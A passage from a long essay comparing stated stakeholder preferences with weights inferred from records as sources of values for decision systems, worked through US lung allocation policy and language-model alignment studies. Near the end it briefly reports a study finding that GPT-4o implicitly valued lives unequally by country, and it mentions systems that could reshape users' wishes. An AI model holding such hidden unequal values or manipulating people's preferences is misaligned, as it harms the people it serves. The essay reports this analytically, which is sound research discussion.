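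The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, so people chose the young roughly three times out of four. They also favoured women, fit people and people of higher status, but less strongly.

The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of countries that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a cluster of mostly Latin American countries. People in countries with more unequal incomes tended to give more priority to higher-status characters.

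In 2017, a German ethics commission published rules for automated driving. It agreed with the respondents that human life comes before animal life, and it left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save more. But it prohibited any distinction based on personal features such as age.

Awad and colleagues warned that officials who refuse to give children priority will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car sacrifices children in such a dilemma. They did not conclude that the commission was wrong. That warning gives officials a good reason to explain the rule well, but it is not evidence that the rule is mistaken.

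The researchers said they wanted to start a global conversation and tell policymakers what the public expects. They wrote that public preferences need not be the "primary arbiter" of policy and that their data were not the final word. But they also hoped that communities would decide what is right and that machines would then "unerringly follow" those preferences, which would give preferences a much larger role.

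Visitors to the website chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of their countries. Awad and colleagues acknowledged this, but pointed out that the differences between countries matched known cultural groupings. They added that their sample was arguably close to the technically minded internet users who will adopt driverless cars first. The match with cultural groupings suggests that the answers measured something real, but the sample still left out people without internet access, who will also be affected by these cars as pedestrians.

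Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) raise the problem of prejudice. They do not object to the Moral Machine data as a summary of what people prefer, only to building the results into cars as ethics. A culture might place less value on members of an ethnic minority. The Moral Machine left race out of its dilemmas, so this prejudice could not appear in the results. But leaving it out was an ethical choice made by the designers, not the respondents. They could have left out social status for the same reason, but they included it.

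The dilemmas were also unrealistic, because they assumed certainty about who everyone was and who would die. Awad and colleagues admitted this but said that adding uncertainty would have made the study unmanageable. They also argued that people need to agree on rules in advance, however rare such crashes are. That is a fair defence of asking about crashes, but choices between certain deaths reveal little about how people would want a driverless car to divide small risks between its passengers and nearby cyclists, which it does on every trip.

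*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) argued that people appeared to prefer unequal treatment because they were forced to choose. When people could say that a car should treat different kinds of people equally, most did. The Moral Machine team replied that the wording had influenced the answers. As Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?* reports, treating children and elderly people equally could also be described as killing them indiscriminately, which sounds much worse.

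The team also released answers from a page where visitors set a slider for each factor, and these again favoured unequal treatment. However, each slider started at the position implied by the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left it. Whether the public agrees with the German rule on age depends partly on how researchers ask, so neither side can confidently claim public support.

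### Why ask the people affected

One argument for stakeholders is that people have to live with an agent's decisions, which many think entitles them to a say whether or not their answers are correct. Baum compares the idea to the American slogan "no taxation without representation". If patients had helped to set the weights, B would have lost under a rule that people in the same position had accepted. B could also ask the committee that approved the weights to justify them, and the hospital could replace its members. Nobody is answerable in the same way for a coefficient that a computer fitted to old decisions.

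Stakeholders also know things that experts do not. A patient who has spent a year waiting for a liver knows what the wait does to a job and a family. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues warn that projects fail when they rely only on the views of technical experts or elites.

As an example of a better approach, they describe an online community of more than 400 people from over 20 countries who worked on machine translation for African languages. Participants set the agenda by vote, supplied and checked the data, and built the models, moving between roles as they wished. They could shape the project's goals as well as its results, which few respondents to a survey about organ allocation can do.

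### Who counts, how to measure and how to combine

These arguments depend on how designers carry out the consultation. Baum identifies three decisions they cannot avoid: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them).

To illustrate standing, Baum imagines a driverless car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants. High speed suits them, but it uses more energy and causes more pollution for everyone else, who had no say. He cites a study that found energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 percent, depending on how designers programmed the car.

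In the liver case, the people without a say include children and people who are healthy now but will need a transplant in ten years. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Parents can speak for children, and the hospital could appoint someone to speak for future patients, but whom it appoints can affect the weights. For example, giving priority to past living donors disadvantages other patients on today's list, while much of the benefit goes to future patients if the policy encourages more people to donate.

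An open invitation still leaves some people out, and Birhane and colleagues note that they are typically the worst-off, including people with low literacy, little free time or no useful contacts. Small samples make such gaps more likely. Even if the researchers in the heart-transplant study had drawn their 26 respondents at random, a group making up 5 percent of patients would have had about a one in four chance of being left out entirely.

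To illustrate the problem of measuring people's values, Baum imagines an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. Her car will go fast if it learns from her driving, but it will save energy if it learns from what she says about how she ought to drive. Either source could reflect her true view, and the designer has to choose between them.

Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future. The estimated rates ranged from −6 percent, which makes later benefits count for more than earlier ones, to infinity, which makes later benefits count for nothing. A much smaller difference could change whether A or B gets the liver. With weights of 0.3 on urgency and 0.7 on years of life, B gets it without discounting. If the hospital discounts later years of life at 20 percent a year, A's six years score 0.68 instead of 0.30, and B's sixteen score 0.97 instead of 0.80. A then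 gets the liver, with a total score of 0.75 to B's 0.74.

Aggregation risks letting a majority win every dispute, and organised groups can exploit it. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, shows that people can rig the result by giving standing only to their allies, asking loaded questions, or grouping voters to suit one side. In an open online survey about organs, a large patients' association could ask all its members to respond.

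Teachers and philosophers also try to change people's values, so not every such attempt is wrong. Designers therefore need a standard for telling acceptable influence from unacceptable. Baum argues that they cannot get this standard from the public's combined values, because the influence may already have changed those values. Similarly, a vote on who may vote requires an earlier decision about who can take part.

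Baum sees this as a reason to consider ethical views chosen in advance, but somebody has to choose those too. A consultation has the advantage that the hospital can publish its starting rules, let excluded groups challenge them, and repeat the consultation under better ones.

### Consultation without power

People can take part in a consultation and still have no influence on the outcome. Birhane and colleagues quote Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Such participation also lets those in charge claim that they considered every side. Birhane and colleagues give the example of British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, which used local chiefs to enforce its rules, giving those rules a false appearance of local consent.

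The US kidney exercise was far more open than that, but its participants still could not decide the result. The workgroup gave proximity a higher weight than they had. A hospital that changes its participants' weights in this way should publish both sets and explain the difference.

Birhane and colleagues also argue that consultations run by private bodies cannot substitute for democratic politics on matters of serious public concern. Organ allocation is plausibly such a matter. A survey can inform the legislature or public agency with authority over the rules, but it does not give respondents that authority.

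### What records offer

Records have advantages over a consultation. The hospital's log covers every patient who reached the committee, including those who would never have answered a survey. The committee knew its decisions would affect real people. And nobody can use a persuasive speech or a loaded question to change ten years of decisions already made.

Records can also reveal priorities that people would deny. If a committee says it ignores insurance but well-insured patients keep getting priority, the hospital should investigate the pattern without copying it into the agent's values.

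Each of these strengths has limits. The log omits patients whose doctors never referred them, so standing is a problem here too. Persuasion can't change past decisions, but once hospitals know that their future decisions will determine the weights, they have a reason to choose and describe cases with the weights in mind.

The people in the records may also never have agreed to having their data used this way. Birhane and colleagues object to the idea that people "participate" in AI when developers harvest their social-media posts, because people cannot participate without knowing it. A patient might let researchers use her records to predict survival, but object if they used her decision to decline an organ as evidence of how much she values her life.

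In 2018, members of a Māori community in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language over ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They then refused to give companies the recordings, arguing that outsiders would use them to shape the future of the language. They insisted that Māori people should build any technology based on the recordings and be the first to benefit from it.

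Records can also preserve injustice. The main example in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) is wasta, the use of personal connections to get jobs and services. About nine in ten survey respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said getting a job this way was common. In Lebanon, 54 percent of citizens had used connections to get public services. Kazeev and Phan describe this as a sensible response to bad institutions, not a defect of character. An AI system that learned from such behaviour would help people use connections more effectively, and so help keep those institutions in place.

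The same can happen with an individual's choices. Suppose patients from a poor rural district often turn down livers because they cannot afford to travel to the hospital. An analyst who did not know this could conclude that they place a low value on extra years of life. If the program then gave those years less weight for rural patients, it would treat them worse because they are poor.

Hardship can shape survey answers too, because people who have never had good care may expect little. But researchers can ask survey respondents what they would choose if travel were free and let them explain their answers. Stakeholders have the better claim to set the weights for this reason and because somebody must be answerable for them. Records are better suited to forecasting the weights' effects and exposing the prejudices of whoever sets them.

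### Should preferences be the basis at all?

Some researchers think both sources are the wrong starting point because both rely on preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a common "preferentist" approach. It treats human behaviour as an attempt to satisfy preferences, equates rationality with maximising expected utility, and aims to make AI satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

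They object that people build their preferences out of values and reasons, and that preferences change with circumstances. People adapt their wishes to what is available, sometimes under oppression, and an AI system that serves such preferences may support the oppression. The problem gets worse if the system can also influence what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that high satisfaction does not show whether a system respects people's choices or has changed their wishes to suit itself.

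Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to keep preferences, but treat them as evidence of what people value. Much of the data that developers call preferences is already evidence of this kind. When people rate a chatbot's answers for helpfulness or honesty, they are judging whether the answers meet a standard, not reporting what they want for themselves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that these judgements stay as they were when developers collected them, so the finished model does not reflect later changes in people and their circumstances.

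Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a language model that can write copyrighted short stories. Most users might say that they would enjoy it. Their answers establish what would please users but not what the model should do, because copyright holders have a claim that remains however many users approve. It may be right to give those copyright holders a veto.

They propose that everyone with a stake in an AI system negotiate the standards it follows, which should suit its role. A chatbot would follow the standards of a good assistant, and a driverless car would obey the rules of the road. For the liver program, patients, surgeons and donors' families might agree that the hospital must never consider wealth and must give reasons for each decision.

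The parties may not agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers could use standards that people would hypothetically agree to, and that people who disagree can often use separate systems. They also expect people to agree on standards more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome.

Separate systems don't help when two patients need the same liver, and somebody would have to judge what the patients would hypothetically accept. Agreement on standards may also not be enough for the hospital, since everyone could accept "help the sickest" and "do not waste organs" and still disagree about A and B. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow a single numerical score in narrow tasks where people will trade their values against each other and face no sharp moral dilemma. Organ allocation is narrow, but it involves many such dilemmas.

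Kazeev and Phan share the objection to preferences but distrust negotiation, because parties with bad values could agree on bad standards. They instead propose a fixed minimum standard, under which an AI system should aim for competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It could write a persuasive sales pitch, for example, but not invent a customer's testimonial. Beyond that minimum, it should adapt to local customs and reasonable differences in values. They argue that each part of the minimum standard has a benchmark independent of public opinion, such as whether a claim is true or whether a treatment worked.

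The democratic objection is that nobody elected the people who would set this floor, and that rules negotiated by citizens have a legitimacy that expert principles lack. Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that a fair procedure does not guarantee a good result. They add that training on pooled preferences is hardly democratic, because it reflects whichever people a company paid to give feedback. This last argument is strong against current training methods but weak against an elected legislature or a well-run public consultation.

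The floor may also exclude less than they suggest. They say such commitments keep an AI system from endorsing caste segregation. But they define the rule of law mainly as applying rules predictably and uniformly, and a government could apply a segregation law that way. To rule that out, the floor would need a principle of equal treatment, which no external benchmark can supply.

The floor would stop the liver program from falsifying a patient's urgency or helping someone bribe the committee, but it would not determine whether A or B gets the liver, since the hospital could give it to either of them accurately, honestly and lawfully. Kazeev and Phan leave such trade-offs to people's differing values, so even under their proposal the hospital would need someone with the authority to set the weight on urgency.

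## How the source changes the decisions: lung allocation and language models

Researchers have derived both kinds of weights for allocating donor lungs in the United States. One set comes from a statistical analysis of how the old allocation rules ranked patients in 2018, and the other from 196 people who said in 2020 what should count. The old rules gave distance much more influence than those people wanted, although the best-known figure for the gap is too large.

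### The weights inside the old rules

Until March 2023, a computer sorted the candidates for each adult donor's lungs into 36 classes, and everyone in a higher class came before everyone in a lower one. The classes depended first on distance, which was divided into six zones, the nearest covering patients whose hospital was within 250 nautical miles of the donor. Within each zone, patients aged 12 or over came ahead of younger children, and patients with the donor's own blood type came ahead of those with a compatible one. Medical need decided the order only within a class, through the lung allocation score (LAS), which ran from 0 to 100 and combined urgency with expected survival after a transplant, counting urgency twice as much.

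These rules contained no weight for distance or anything else outside the LAS. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, looked for the weights that would come closest to reproducing them. They used 6,466 match runs, the ranked lists that the computer produced for adult donors in 2018, with an average of 402 candidates on each. They treated every list as a series of choices. The program "chose" the top patient over everyone below, then the second patient over everyone who remained, and so on. A logit model fitted to these choices gave each patient a score:

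Score = 0.040 × LAS − 0.007 × distance − 1.601 (if under 12) ± 1.008 (plus for the donor's own blood type, minus for any other)

To compare the attributes, Stewart and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by the range of the attribute in their data. Dividing by the total gives the percentages. (Distances here and below are in nautical miles.)

| Attribute | Range in the data | Largest effect on the score | Share of total |
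|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | 0 to 4,415 miles | 30.91 | 81% |
| Medical priority (LAS) | 0.07 to 96.23 | 3.85 | 10% |
| Blood type | Same as donor's or not | 2.02 | 5% |
| Age | Under 12 or not | 1.60 | 4% |

In *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation*, an interview with staff at UNOS, the contractor that ran the organ network, policy strategist James Alcorn recalled that many people were "shocked" by the weight given to proximity. They had known geography mattered, but nobody had put a number on it before.

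This is an unusual kind of revealed preference, because the choices were made by a program applying fixed rules, not by a person. Such rules leave no room for private reasons or mistakes, so the noise in the model mostly reflects the mismatch between a simple formula and the rules. Stewart and colleagues also warned that policymakers might not have intended these weights. A committee that set a 250-mile radius had not necessarily considered how many miles should offset a given difference in medical need.

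### Why 81 percent misleads

The figure of 81 percent compares a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 miles away, a distance at which a transplant may not even be feasible. With the same coefficients and a shorter range, proximity takes a smaller share:

| Longest distance considered | Proximity | Medical priority |
|---|---|---|
| 4,415 miles | 81% | 10% |
| 1,000 miles | 48% | 27% |
| 500 miles | 32% | 35% |

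In *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, Alcorn (2020) acknowledged the problem in a footnote but added that proximity still outweighed the other factors at less extreme distances. With the published coefficients, this is true only if the range of distances exceeds about 550 miles.

An exchange rate avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on the range. Under the fitted formula, 25 points of LAS are worth 143 miles. A patient with an LAS of 45 therefore ranks ahead of a patient with an LAS of 70 who is 150 miles further away.

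But the old rules had no such exchange rate either. Distance had no effect within a zone, but across a zone boundary it outweighed any medical need. The coefficient of −0.007 averages these two effects, so the fitted formula can rank patients differently from the rules it came from, by giving distance more weight within a zone and less across a boundary. The first pair below is Stewart and colleagues' example, and the second applies their formula to two invented patients. All four patients are adults with the donor's blood type.

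| Patients | Old rules put first | Fitted scores | Formula puts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAS 50 at 200 miles, or LAS 90 at 251 miles | LAS 50 | 1.61 and 2.85 | LAS 90 |
| LAS 45 at 10 miles, or LAS 65 at 240 miles | LAS 65 | 2.74 and 1.93 | LAS 45 |

In the first pair, the formula corrects what most people would call a fault in the rules. In the second, it favors the closer patient, which the rules did not do within 250 miles. Stewart and colleagues checked 2,359 of the lists and found an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.80, so the formula and the rules put about nine pairs of patients out of ten in the same order. The formula therefore summarizes the old policy well, but the pairs it orders differently include many of the cases near a boundary that had made people want a new policy.

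### What 196 people said in 2020

OPTN, the US organ network, then used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) to ask people what the weights should be. Professionals at transplant hospitals made up 44 percent of the 196 participants and patients 31 percent. Alcorn reported that participants spent an average of eight minutes on the exercise. The lung committee, which drafts the allocation rules, answered the same questions separately.

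| Attribute | Inferred from old rules | Committee's answers | Community's answers | Score in use from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% | 25% |
| Patient's age | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| Proximity or placement efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Patient's biology | 5% | 19% | 18% | 15% |
| Past living donor | not in rules | 9% | 11% | 5% |

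The community column gives six groups of participants equal weight so that hospital staff do not dominate it, and it adds up to 98 because of rounding. The committee's weight for biology is corrected here to 19 percent, because the 10 percent in Alcorn's table is probably a misprint. With 10, the committee's column would add up to only 91. With 19, it adds up to 100 and matches the split Alcorn reported, which was 54 to 46 between equity (biology, age and past donors) and utility (the rest).

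Some rows compare different things. In the old rules for adult lungs, the 4 percent for age counted against children under 12, while the AHP weights of 26 and 22 percent favour patients under 18. The disagreement about children was therefore larger than the table suggests, although the old rules put children first for lungs from young donors. "Biology" meant having the same blood type as the donor in the old rules, but in the AHP exercise it meant extra help for patients who are hard to match because of their blood type, antibodies or height.

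The community was also divided. The old LAS split its weight 67 to 33 between urgency and survival after the transplant. Hospital professionals wanted 56 to 44, and members of the public wanted 36 to 64, nearly the reverse of the LAS split. Staff at organ recovery organisations ranked past living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Alcorn told the committee not to treat the exercise as an opinion poll and to read people's comments alongside the numbers.

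### The same two patients under each set of weights

Suppose two patients differ only in urgency and proximity, so only these two attributes affect their order. Patient A scores 0.5 for urgency and 0.95 for proximity, and patient B scores 0.9 and 0.75.

| Weights | Urgency | Proximity | Total for A | Total for B | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred, 4,415-mile scale | 7 | 81 | 80 | 67 | A |
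| Inferred, 1,000-mile scale | 18 | 48 | 55 | 52 | A |
| Inferred, 500-mile scale | 23 | 32 | 42 | 45 | B |
| Committee's answers | 27 | 9 | 22 | 31 | B |
| Community's answers | 18 | 10 | 19 | 24 | B |

With the headline weights, who gets the lungs depends on where the weights came from. The lungs go to the nearer patient under the inferred weights and to the more urgent patient under both sets of stated weights.

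The middle rows show how much of this depends on the scale. All three inferred rows use the same formula, but the proximity scores stand for different distances. B is 883 miles further from the donor than A on the longest scale, 200 miles further on the 1,000-mile scale, and 100 miles further on the 500-mile scale, where even the old policy's weights favour B. The two sources therefore lead to different choices when the more urgent patient is far away, and can lead to the same choice when the extra distance is small. The difference between them cannot be stated exactly, because the AHP exercise covered broad goals such as improving "placement efficiency" rather than particular distances.

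### How the committee used both

Alcorn called the plan a "gap analysis". The committee would compare the inferred weights with the stated ones and consider both alongside its own priorities and the law. The inferred weights would also provide a fallback policy if the community could not agree on anything more ambitious.

The committee had a legal reason not to copy the old weight on distance. Federal regulations allow a patient's place of listing to affect allocation only as far as other requirements, such as the efficient placement of organs, make it necessary. The committee could see from the records that proximity had dominated, but could not establish from them that efficiency required it to.

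*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes what followed. The registry that runs OPTN's simulations first tested four sets of weights. Two were close to the AHP answers, one gave efficiency 40 percent of the weight, and one gave biology 40 percent. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then used machine learning to map the trade-offs between goals. They found, for example, that raising the weight for children above 30 percent would not benefit children any further. The committee also began measuring survival at five years after a transplant instead of one, partly because participants said one year was too short.

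A second round tested six sets of weights. They varied the weight on efficiency and the balance between urgency and survival after the transplant. Three of them show what was at stake:

| Simulated result | Old rules | Efficiency 10%, equal balance | Efficiency 10%, urgency counts double | Efficiency 20%, equal balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 231 | 280 |
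| Recipients who died within two years | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.7% | 24.1% |
| Median distance, donor to recipient | 195 miles | 353 miles | 345 miles | 236 miles |

The committee chose the first of the new options, which gives urgency and survival after the transplant equal weight. The simulation predicted 29 more deaths on the waiting list than if urgency had counted double, and almost the same survival two years after the transplant. The choice can therefore be justified only by survival over a longer period, or by the view that survival after the transplant deserves equal weight. The community's answers supported that view, giving 18 percent to urgency and 19 percent to later survival, but the committee's own AHP answers favored urgency, 27 percent to 10.

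Here the stakeholders' priorities appear to have affected the policy in a way that data on deaths alone would not have. But in the final weights, the committee gave urgency more weight than the community had, and gave past living donors less than half as much. The political economist David Weimer watched more than 100 OPTN committee meetings between 2021 and 2023. He concluded in *Negotiating Values* (2025) that the AHP numbers influenced the lung score, and that for other organs the exercise became more useful for drawing comments from the public. He also found that the committees could not separate their discussion of values from predictions about what each set of weights would do.

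### Results since March 2023

The new score took effect on March 9, 2023. OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution* reports results for the first year, which can be set beside the simulation of the chosen weights:

| | Simulated | Observed in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 to 260 (down 40%) | 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years (down 29%) |
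| Median distance | 195 to 353 miles | 192 to 385 miles |
| Transplants per 100 patient-years | 177 to 160 (down 10%) | 281 to 327 (up 16%) |

A patient-year is one patient waiting for one year. The observed figure for deaths includes patients who became too sick for a transplant. The simulation was roughly right about distance and the direction of the change in deaths. It wrongly predicted that the transplant rate would fall because less urgent patients would wait longer.

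Transplants most likely increased because the supply of lungs grew. The share of donors' lungs that hospitals used rose only from 17.0 to 17.5 percent, so most of the extra transplants probably came from extra donors. Valapour, Masotti and colleagues, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, found that donor numbers had grown significantly, particularly among older donors and those whose hearts had stopped before donation, and that the transplant rate had more than tripled since 2013. The rate was already rising under the old rules, so the new score explains at most part of the 16 percent increase.

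The fall in deaths is better evidence for the new weights, because the simulation had predicted that the weights alone would cause a large fall. But more donors would also have reduced deaths. Valapour and colleagues calculated 13.4 deaths per 100 patient-years among adults in calendar year 2023 and 16.2 in 2024. The rise suggests that the low 2023 figure was partly temporary. When a new system quickly gives transplants to the sickest patients, those still waiting are healthier until new patients join the list. Among the sickest group, the death rate was 36.6 percent lower in 2024 than in 2015, but most of that period came before the new score.

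A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes because the whole country changed systems on the same day, leaving no group under the old rules. Weiss and Hawkins (2024), in *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report*, cautioned that changes in clinical practice could also affect the results and that hospitals could still correct the data. The comparison also cannot show whether fewer deaths on the waiting list justified sending lungs twice as far.

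Monitoring caught one clear mistake. Within three months, patients with blood type O, who make up about half of the waiting list, were receiving fewer transplants. They can accept lungs only from type O donors, while other patients can accept type O lungs as well as their own type. In September 2023, OPTN changed how it converted blood type into points but kept the 5 percent weight. The transplant rate for type O patients rose from 218 to 263 per 100 patient-years, close to its level before the new score.

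Later reports are mostly favourable. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* reports that six-month survival after a transplant was the same before and after the change. When the committee discussed the two-year report, the vice chair was encouraged that the policy was meeting its goals (OPTN, 2025, minutes of May 8). Members also heard that patients with diseases of the lungs' blood vessels were more likely to die or become too sick for a transplant, even after a review board had given them extra points, which suggests that the score underestimates their urgency. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) found signs of better access for women and short patients, but continuing disadvantages for type O patients and those with many antibodies.

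The largest open question is how the score affects survival five years after a transplant. A quarter of the score depends on this outcome, but the first patients to receive lungs under the score will not reach five years until March 2028.

### The weight on distance goes back up

A score affects patients only if people follow the order it produces. The organisations that place organs sometimes skip patients on the list, for instance to avoid wasting a lung that several hospitals have declined. About 15 percent of lungs went to patients out of sequence in 2024. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, linked the rise in skipping to the new score, which had put more distant hospitals near the top of each list.

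On November 17, 2025, the lung committee considered three ways to favour nearby patients more strongly. According to the minutes (OPTN, 2025), 12 members voted to change nothing until they had monitored the problem for longer. When asked to name a fallback in case the board insisted on a change, nine chose to raise the weight on efficiency to 15 percent with a new distance scale, and three abstained. The board adopted the fallback as an emergency measure three days later, and it took effect on May 7, 2026.

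OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains that the other weights fell in proportion, so urgency and survival after the transplant went from 25 to 23.6 percent each. This sounds like a modest adjustment. But the new scale also makes points fall much faster between 400 and 1,000 miles, and the formulas in the policy show what the two changes do together:

| Efficiency points for a patient | Before May 2026 | Since May 2026 |
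|---|---|---|
| 250 miles from the donor | 8.65 | 12.90 |
| 1,000 miles from the donor | 7.18 | 3.75 |
| Difference | 1.47 | 9.15 |

The weight rose by half, but the penalty for those 750 miles became about six times as large. On the old scale, a weight of 15 percent would have given a penalty of only 2.2 points.

To see what this means for patients, it helps to know how the score measures urgency. If W is the number of days a patient can expect to live during the next year without a transplant, then before the change:

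Urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − W/365) − 1) / 24

The curve is steep, so a patient with half a year to live gets about 4 of the 25 points. Suppose a patient 250 miles from the donor has a W of 335 days. An otherwise identical patient 1,000 miles away used to come first if their own W was about 252 days or less. Since May 2026 the cutoff has been about 97 days, so a distant patient who could expect to live for five months now comes second instead of first.

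Critics have focused on the five percentage points and the process. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation strongly opposed the change (ISHLT, 2026). It argued that out-of-sequence placements had returned to their earlier level by November 2025, and that OPTN had not completed the modelling its committee had asked for. In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, LifeLink of Georgia, which recovers organs from donors, asked the board to explain why it had departed from its expert committee's advice.

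HRSA had some evidence for its position. Its representative told the committee that compliance had fallen more in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new score had changed allocation most, than in the West, where it had changed little. This regional comparison is more informative than a national before-and-after comparison, but it does not show that a stronger preference for nearby patients would restore compliance. A registry representative warned that such a preference could make the problem worse, because hospitals might try to compensate for reduced access for their short patients and those with type O blood. In the committee's simulations, the adopted option shortened the median trip by about 100 miles and slightly raised deaths on the waiting list, though the increase was within the margin of error.

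A board set the new weight to solve a practical problem, rather than basing it on the old match runs or on the people who took part in 2020. It acted against the recommendation of the committee that had weighed both sources. The weight will expire after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently.

Out-of-sequence placements also mean that transplant records, which show who received the lungs, don't always match the order the policy recommended, which is recorded in match runs. An analyst who inferred weights from the 2024 transplants would get a mixture of the official score and the habits of the people who departed from it.

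No other organ has yet moved to the system used for lungs. Weimer found that by 2023 the work of switching was nearly complete for kidneys and pancreases and well under way for livers. HRSA then told OPTN to pause that work until out-of-sequence placements were under control. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review*, officials were still reviewing three draft proposals on that problem in January 2026. OPTN has therefore not used the weights from the 2022 kidney exercise to allocate kidneys.

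### Language models and public principles

Developers of language models can also choose between sources. They can train a model on people's pooled comparisons of responses, as in RLHF, or ask people for principles and train the model to follow them.

The best-known experiment with public principles is *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. It built on a method in which a model evaluates responses against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and is then trained on those evaluations. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers kept rules that had broad support across groups with different opinions and edited them into a public constitution.

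Its ideas overlapped by about half with those in the constitution that Anthropic had written itself. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers then trained one model on each constitution and compared them:

- On tests of language understanding and mathematics, the two performed equally well, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless.
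- The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test that measures how often a model relies on stereotypes to answer ambiguous questions.
- The two models reflected similar political views.
- On contentious subjects, the public model was more inclined to reframe the question positively, where the other tended to refuse.

These results show that public input can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. They do not show that principles work better than preference data, because both models learned from principles. They also do not show that public authorship caused the lower bias, because Anthropic's staff could have written the same sentences about impartiality, and a model trained on them would presumably have behaved the same way. The source of the principles does affect who can claim authority for them.

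OpenAI used people's comparisons to check a set of principles. In its collective alignment work, published in August 2025, more than 1,000 people from various countries ranked possible responses to questions on which people's values differ. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The two largely agreed, and OpenAI revised parts of the document where they did not. This resembles the lung committee's gap analysis, with OpenAI deciding which gaps to close. OpenAI did not compare models trained on the two sources.

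*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, comes closest to the lung case because it produced numerical utilities. The researchers made language models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models gave more coherent answers, but some of the implied values were disturbing: GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. No developer had chosen these values, and like the old rules' weight on distance, they became visible only when somebody fitted a formula to the choices. As in the kidney surveys, forced choices may have exaggerated slight preferences, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain.

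The researchers then trained a smaller model to adopt the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a language model played the members using profiles based on US census data. This reduced the smaller model's political bias, even on questions outside the training. The experiment shows that developers can replace one set of utilities with another, but not what a real assembly would have wanted. In kidney surveys, simulated respondents have given much more uniform answers than people do.

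Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the public should have a say in more than the final stage of training. They identify earlier decisions in which affected people have an interest, including whether to build a system, which data to collect, who labels the data and what the system should optimise. They ran no experiments, but their conceptual framework points to a limit of the public constitution, since its participants chose principles after Anthropic had settled the model's training data and purpose.

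To compare the two sources directly, researchers would train one copy of a model on a group's comparisons of responses and another copy on principles the same group wrote, then ask the group to judge both copies on new questions. The experiments by Anthropic, OpenAI and Mazeika's team each include part of this design, but none compares the two sources directly.

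## Using both sources together and revising the result

The lung committee compared the inferred weights with the stated ones and then chose its own. The comparison showed where the old rules and the public differed, but not how far to move from one towards the other. More systematic methods use each source for a different purpose, combine them statistically, let people choose between models, or test public preferences against ethical theory.

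### Choosing weights after seeing their effects

The expected-utility formula suggests a natural division of labour: people decide how much each result counts, and data predict the results. But people find it hard to set weights on things as different as blood type and distance. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, argued that committees should instead debate the results they want, such as fewer deaths or shorter trips, and let a computer find weights that produce them. Their method for lungs had three steps:

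1. They drew 10,000 sets of six weights at random and ran each set 20 times through a simulator, using records of 6,546 patients and 3,326 lungs from 2009 to 2011.
2. For each of 47 results, such as deaths on the waiting list, they fitted a simple formula that predicts the result from the weights. On sets of weights held back for testing, the formulas explained between 85 and 99 percent of the variation.
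3. The committee could then name one result to improve and set limits on the others, and a solver found suitable weights in seconds.

In symbols, if w is the set of weights, r1 is the result to improve and b2, b3 and so on are the limits, the solver looks for:

the w that minimises r1(w), subject to r2(w) ≤ b2, r3(w) ≤ b3, ...

Repeating the third step with different limits on travel produces a trade-off curve. Deaths fell quickly as the weight on placement efficiency dropped to about 10 percent, and more slowly below that. The committee adopted 10 percent, which was also the community's average answer in the AHP exercise.

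The bend in the curve shows where each extra mile starts to save fewer lives, but not how many miles a life is worth. A committee that cared only about deaths would have accepted more miles to save more lives. The curve also depended on earlier value judgments, including the decision to weight urgency and survival after the transplant equally.

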